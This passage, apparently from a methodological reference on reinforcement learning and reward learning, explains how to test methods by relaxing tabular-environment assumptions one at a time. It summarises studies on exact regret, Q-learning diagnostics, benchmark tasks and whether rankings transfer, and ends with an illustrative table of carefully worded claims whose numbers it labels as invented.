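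The assumption helps when outcomes are mixtures of a few patterns. Suppose a shop has a million kinds of customer, but each offer moves a customer into one of ten broad groups, and the customer and the offer affect only the probability of each group. If the reward is also linear in those probabilities, ten features are enough. In a tabular environment, a researcher can check a proposed list of features exactly by testing whether linear combinations of them reproduce the reward and every column of the transition table.

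## Enlarging the testbed one assumption at a time

The theorems in the last section give different answers for a grid and a robot because they make different assumptions. A researcher with a result from a tabular environment often can't tell which of the environment's assumptions the result depends on. One way to find out is to relax the assumptions one at a time, starting with the changes that still allow exact scoring.

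| Change | What the researcher can still measure | What a drop in performance can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The learner gets features instead of cell numbers | Exact regret, and a reference posterior to compare with | The features or the network confuse different states |
| The learner no longer gets the transition probabilities | The same | It has too little experience or explores badly |
| The test environment differs from the training environment | Exact regret in both | The data left the reward ambiguous, or the learner generalised wrongly |
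| Images from a simulator replace the grid | Return under the true reward, and regret if someone has computed the optimum | Features, inference and planning may all contribute |
| People replace the simulated demonstrator | Predictions of held-out choices, and people's judgements of the behaviour | Any of the above, or a wrong model of people |

The simulated demonstrator stays the same until the last step, because a mismatch between the demonstrator and the learner's model needs its own test. Whenever performance drops after a change, the researcher should undo the change and check that performance recovers.

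Two changes made together can increase regret by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose regret is 5 in the original test, 10 with new features, 8 without the transition probabilities, and 30 with both changes. The separate increases are 5 and 3, but the joint increase is 25, so 17 points come from the combination. A researcher needs all four results to see this, and computing them in a small grid takes little time.

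### The same grid with different inputs

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) studied agents that use a neural network to estimate Q-values. They built eight tabular domains: four grids of 16 by 16 or 64 by 64 cells, a chain where one wrong move sends the agent back to the start, a pendulum and a car on a hill, both with rounded positions and speeds, and a random graph with 256 states.

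In the grids, the researchers tested three kinds of network input: a separate input for every cell, the cell's row and column, or a list of random numbers assigned to the cell. With random lists, each of the smaller grid's 256 cells gets only 16 numbers, so the descriptions overlap. The moves and rewards didn't change, so the researchers could still compute the optimal Q-values and compare the network's estimates with them.

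The agents received the true reward, so these experiments test planning rather than reward inference. But a reward learner that plans with a neural network can make the same errors.

Their method, fitted Q-iteration, repeats two operations. It calculates target Q-values from the current estimates, as a sweep of value iteration does, then trains the network to reproduce the targets. Fu and colleagues began with every state and the true transition probabilities, then replaced these with sampled moves, and finally let the agent store and reuse old moves in a replay buffer. This let them examine several possible sources of error:

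| Possible source of error | What they varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A network that is too small | Number of units | Small networks had lower returns |
| Too few samples | Number of moves, and training steps per move | More moves helped, but too many training steps on the same moves hurt |
| Targets that keep changing | Speed of the changes | Fast changes were usually best, but slower ones helped the two smallest networks slightly |
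| A changing mix of states | Size of the shift between rounds | Little correlation with returns |
| Uneven attention to states | Weight given to each state and action | Spreading the weight widely worked best |

A small network can fail because it can't represent good Q-values or because training doesn't find them. To separate these explanations, Fu and colleagues also fitted each network directly to the optimal Q-values. Small networks often came much closer to the optimum this way than by fitted Q-iteration, so part of the shortfall came from training, possibly because the network has to represent all the intermediate targets as well as the final ones. The estimates grew without limit in only 0.9% of the experiments.

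Exact scoring also let the researchers test how much a better stopping rule could improve returns. In one test, they stopped each round of training when the policy's true return was highest, which a user without the table couldn't do. Returns improved only modestly.

Some of these findings also held on simulated robots, where large networks again did best and estimates rarely grew without limit. But two methods that scored almost the same in the tabular domains performed differently on the robots. One was prioritised replay, which trains most often on moves where the Q-values fit badly, and the other was AFM, which Fu and colleagues had designed. In the tabular domains, with the larger of two networks, the normalised return was 0.49 for prioritised replay and 0.48 for AFM. On the robots, prioritised replay did poorly, while AFM substantially improved one of the two algorithms they added it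 to.

### When more data about the best action makes the policy worse

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) revisits which states the data should cover, using agents trained on fixed datasets in tabular grids and in three control tasks with continuous states. Data spread evenly over states and actions tended to give higher returns in all of these environments, so the finding also held outside the tabular setting, at least in small tasks.

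Another MDP, with four states, two of which end the episode, shows how features and data interact. In state 1, the correct action gives a reward of 100 and nearly always ends the episode, while the wrong one gives −10 and leads to state 2. In state 2, the correct action gives 30 and the wrong one gives −35. The features force the estimate for the wrong action in state 2 to be 1.25 times the estimate for the correct action in state 1. The true values are −35 and 100.3, so the two estimates can't both be accurate, and the fitted values depend on how often each action appears in the data.

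| Share of the right action in state 1 among these two actions | State 1: right action | State 1: wrong action | State 2: right action | State 2: wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| 70% | 49 | 51 | 30 | 61 |

With equal shares, the agent chooses correctly in both states. At 70%, it chooses wrongly in both and earns −45 instead of 100.3. Santos and colleagues found the same reversal in their experiments once the share passed about 65%. With a separate feature for every state and action, any share would give the right policy. A drop after a change of features may therefore also depend on the dataset, so the test is worth repeating with a different mix of data before attributing the drop to the features alone.

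### New starts and goals in a 7 by 7 grid

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, tested whether an agent can reach a goal in a cell that was never a goal in training. The grid has 25 free cells surrounded by walls. The agent trained on 1 to 16 pairs of start and goal cells, then faced ten pairs with new goals. The table shows how often it reached the goal within 100 moves, averaged over 20 repetitions.

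| Training pairs | Deep Q-learning | REINFORCE | REINFORCE, agent-centred view | REINFORCE, agent-centred view and symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 18% | 35% | 89% |
| 4 | 9% | 26% | 88% | 97% |
| 16 | 5% | 28% | 90% | 100% |

An agent that moved at random would reach the goal in over 80% of these games, because it needs only about 56 moves on average. The first two methods therefore did much worse than random movement. For a given position of the agent, the input is almost the same wherever the goal is, so the agent tends to head for an old goal. Deep Q-learning always took the action with the highest Q-value and got stuck in loops, moving up from one cell and straight back down from the next. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, picks actions at random according to learned probabilities, so it can escape these loops. Charniak noticed that choosing randomly also helped Q-learning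 a lot, so the gap between the two columns comes partly from how the agents chose actions in the test.

The agent-centred view contains the same information but always puts the agent in the middle of the picture, so what the network learns about a wall on the agent's left in one place applies everywhere. With 16 training pairs, this change reduced wasted moves in completed games from 14.6 to 2.3, which is a clearer sign of learning than the completion rate. The last column also builds in the assumption that the grid works the same way when turned or reflected. That is true here, but it would be false if a wind always blew upwards.

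The same design could also test how well a learned reward transfers to new layouts. The researcher would infer a reward from demonstrations in the training layouts and plan with it exactly in the new ones. Any regret would come from the reward, since no policy network would be involved.

### Withholding the transition probabilities

When the learner is no longer given the transition probabilities, the researcher can still use them to calculate regret and split it into losses from data, inference and planning. The researcher can also look for the source of the regret by giving the learner increasing amounts of experience. If regret falls to the level it had with known probabilities, the learner only lacked data. If it levels off above that, the problem is more likely how the learner explores or plans.

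Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, made a set of small tasks for this kind of diagnosis, each with a single difficulty. They calculated the expected return exectly in tasks with discrete states and averaged 1,000 episodes in the others. These are six of the nine kinds of task:

| Task | Difficulty | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Half the time, a shortcut leads to a reward of −100 | Maximum entropy IRL did badly, but its causal version did well |
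| EarlyTerm | The agent can end the episode early | Implementations of the same method gave opposite results |
| NoisyObs | Two useful inputs among 20 random ones | Behavioural cloning was nearly optimal |
| Parabola | Continuous actions | Behavioural cloning was close to random, while most other methods did well |
| Branching | Only one path of ten correct choices has a reward | Learning from preferences did worse than learning from demonstrations |
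| InitShift | The learner starts where the expert never went | Only learning from preferences succeeded |

RiskyPath exposes an error in how maximum entropy IRL treats chance. The method assumes that the demonstrator picks whole trajectories according to their return, as if it could control the outcome of each move. A trajectory in which the risky shortcut succeeds reaches the goal sooner than the safe path, so it has a higher return. The causal version assumes that the demonstrator controls only which moves it makes.

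A researcher who used only one of the two EarlyTerm tasks could mistake a programming choice for better learning. Some programs treat the end of an episode as worth zero, so a learned reward that is always positive makes the agent prolong the episode, and one that is always negative makes the agent end it. In the task where every true reward was +1, two implementations of the adversarial method GAIL matched the expert and a third did worse than random, and these results reversed in the task where every true reward was −1.

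In Branching, a random agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the reward, so the preference learner rarely had a successful trajectory to compare with the others. Freire and colleagues made 10% of the agent's actions random when it collected trajectories for comparison. This raised the return in Branching and didn't noticeably lower it elsewhere. A bonus for visiting states that rarely appeared in the comparisons also helped in Branching but hurt in two tasks with many states. If they had tested on only one large task, it would have been hard to tell better exploration from excessive exploration.

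In DERAIL, all the demonstrations came from an optimal expert and all the preferences from the true reward, so success there doesn't show that a method can learn from people.

### Shifting the test environment

The InitShift task is small enough to work out by hand. The agent makes two moves, left or right, and ends at one of four leaves. The expert goes right twice and gets a reward of 2. The learner then starts from the left branch, where going left gives 1 and going right gives −1.

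The demonstrations contain no information about which of these two leaves is better. If the prior treats them alike, a learner with the correct posterior can only guess, and its expected regret is 1. But the methods that learned a reward for each state and action did worse than random. The expert only went right in the demonstrations, so these methods tended to reward that move everywhere. Always going right has a regret of 2, of which one point is due to missing data and one to generalising wrongly.

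In larger grids too, a reference posterior can help show whether a method's regret after a shift comes from its algorithm or its data. If the posterior's regret rises as much as the method's, a better algorithm won't help and the learner needs different data. The researcher can begin by moving only the start state and then change the transition probabilities. Changing the transitions is a harder test of a learned reward, because rewards that were equivalent before may no longer be.

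### Computing the optimum behind a video game

Exact scoring can work in larger environments than the word "table" suggests. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, wrote a program that visits every reachable state of a game and records the outcome of every action. Their collection, BRIDGE, has 155 MDPs: 67 from Atari games, 55 from levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds. The largest have tens of millions of states. An agent can play from the screen while the researcher looks up the best possible return in the table.

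This let Laidlaw and colleagues check whether PPO, a common policy gradient method, reached the true optimum. It did so within five million steps in 95 of the 155 MDPs. From game scores alone, they could not have told whether the other 60 runs stopped just short of the optimum or far from it.

They also found that a simple property often predicts PPO's success. In 104 MDPs, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would have the highest value if it moved at random afterwards. PPO solved 77% of these MDPs but only 29% of the others. Existing theoretical bounds, including one that grows with the number of states, didn't correlate well with PPO's success.

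BRIDGE has two limits as a step towards larger problems. It shortens some games to keep the tables manageable, and no episode lasts more than 200 steps. Every MDP is also deterministic with a fixed start, so an agent can succeed by memorising one sequence of actions. A reward learner might likewise do well without generalising to unfamiliar screens. BRIDGE's experiments used the true reward, but a researcher could hide it, generate demonstrations from the optimal policy and calculate the regret of a reward learned from images.

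*Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) starts with a value function and a policy, then constructs a noisy system with continuous states in which that policy is optimal. Because the optimum is known, researchers can measure regret without listing any states, but the systems must have a particular mathematical form.

Without a known optimum, researchers often compare the learner with an expert. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) divides the reward of each episode by the expert's average and calls the result "% optimality". The expert is itself a trained network, so 100% may not be optimal. When rewards are negative, the ratio also gives worse learners higher scores. In Acrobot, one of the three tasks, each step before success gives −1, so a learner that takes 100 steps scores 125% against an expert that takes 80.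 The normalised regret from earlier in this reference avoids this problem by subtracting the random policy's return, which also works with an expert in place of the optimum.

If performance drops at this stage, the researcher can train a second agent on the true reward, as Tien and colleagues did, to help find out whether the learned reward or the planner caused the drop.

### People with a known reward, then people with their own

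Researchers can take one more step, from simulated demonstrators to people, and keep exact scoring by setting the reward themselves. They could pay participants for each point earned in the puddle grid and record their moves. Some participants may also act out of boredom or curiosity, so the payment wouldn't capture everything they care about, but the points would still provide a true reward for calculating regret. If a learner that did well with simulated demonstrators failed with people, the most likely cause would be its model of how people choose.

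When people act on their own preferences, regret can't be computed because the true reward is unknown. A gold reward model can stand in for people, but then the score measures agreement with that model. Despite its title, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) tested its method on six simulated control tasks with ratings that a program generated from the true reward.

With real people, the researcher can test predictions against their held-out choices and ask other people to compare the resulting behaviour without knowing which method produced it. Small differences take many judgements to detect. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, so a rate of 55% is only two standard errors from a tie. A poor result could come from any part of the method, from disagreement among the judges, or from a wrong assumption about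 how people choose. The earlier steps help narrow down the cause because they showed which changes did damage on their own.

### Do rankings carry over?

The best direct evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) asked whether small experiments would have led to the same conclusions as a famous large one. Rainbow is an agent that adds six improvements to deep Q-learning. They estimated that producing the original evidence from 57 Atari games would take 1,425 days on a single graphics processor. They repeated the comparison of these improvements on four small control tasks and five miniature versions of Atari games.

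The main conclusion held, with the combination still the best agent overall, but the value of individual parts varied. Distributional learning, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, sometimes hurt performance when added alone, unlike in the original Atari results. Another version of distributional learning made Rainbow worse on the control tasks but better on most of the miniature games.

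The small tasks also produced a new result that carried over to full Atari games, but only with a newer optimiser. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that a plain squared error trained the basic agent better on the small tasks than the usual loss function, which reduces the influence of large errors. When they then tested 60 full Atari games, the squared error with the newer optimiser clearly beat the original combination of loss and optimiser. With the older optimiser, however, the usual loss tended to be better.

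Small tasks also allow more repetitions. Ten runs of each agent on the control tasks gave confidence intervals too wide to support a conclusion, so the researchers used 100. Before asking whether a ranking transfers, a researcher needs to know that it would hold if the small experiment were repeated.

Other recent work gives mixed evidence. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compared training methods on five simulated four-legged robots. For four of the robots, it reports rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.86, where 1 means the same order, but because these comparisons are between similar robots, they don't show whether a small task predicts a large one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) used small training runs to predict the performance of runs with up to 100 times as much computation. It tested one algorithm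 in two environments, so it shows that larger runs can be predictable when the algorithm and environment stay the same, but doesn't show that results on a grid predict results on a robot.

In reward learning, no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to rank several methods by exact regret in tabular environments and then test that ranking in large ones. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) comes closest in design. It compared eight ways of training language models, some of which use preferences, at four model sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The ranking changed with model size, the task and even the rule for marking answers correct. Changing the loss function within one family of methods moved scores by about 1 percentage point, while changing model size moved them by about 50. But even the smallest model was a neural network, and the preferences were synthetic.

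*Supervised Reward Inference* covered both tabular grids and simulated robot tasks, but used a different version of its method in each. The older methods it outperformed in the grids couldn't run on the robot tasks, so the experiment can't show whether that ranking holds there. QVIRL beat AVRIL on both grids and Atari games, but the gap in Space Invaders could have been noise.

A good test would include at least five methods and record the predicted order before the large runs begin. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, so a complete match would be strong evidence, whereas an unrelated ranking of two methods would match half the time by chance.

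Even when the ranking of two methods stays the same across tasks, the size of the difference between them can vary widely. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a new method, R4, had a higher final return than an older one, QPA, in each of six simulated movement tasks. The advantage was 17% when a two-legged figure had to walk, but when a humanoid had to stand up, R4 scored 537 and QPA scored 6.

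### How to word the claim

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) is a good model. A computer search produced a reward to encourage exploration, and the researchers tested it on a task that the search hadn't used. The agent solved the task in 4 of 20 runs with this reward and in none with the three others in the planned comparison. But the paper also reports that the agent solved it in all 20 runs with an older reward, designed with knowledge of which events mattered, and that the claim about transfer is based on this task alone.

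The example below applies the same care to two imaginary methods, A and B. All the numbers are invented, and each row keeps the earlier changes unless otherwise noted.

| After this step | Claim that the result supports |
|---|---|
| Original table | "On 100 random 8 by 8 grids with a matched demonstrator, A's normalised regret was 0.15 lower than B's (95% interval 0.09 to 0.21)." |
| New features | "A's advantage was 0.10 when the input was the row and column. With random descriptions of the cells, there was no clear difference." |
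| No transition probabilities | "With row and column inputs and 10,000 moves of experience, A still ranked first, by 0.06." |
| New test environment | "After the walls moved, B ranked first by 0.08. A's advantage did not transfer to new layouts." |
| Images | "A scored higher than B in three of five games. The optimal scores are unknown, so these results do not show how much either method lost." |
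| Human data | "On one task, judges preferred A's behaviour in 56% of 400 comparisons (95% interval 51% to 61%). Regret could not be measured." |
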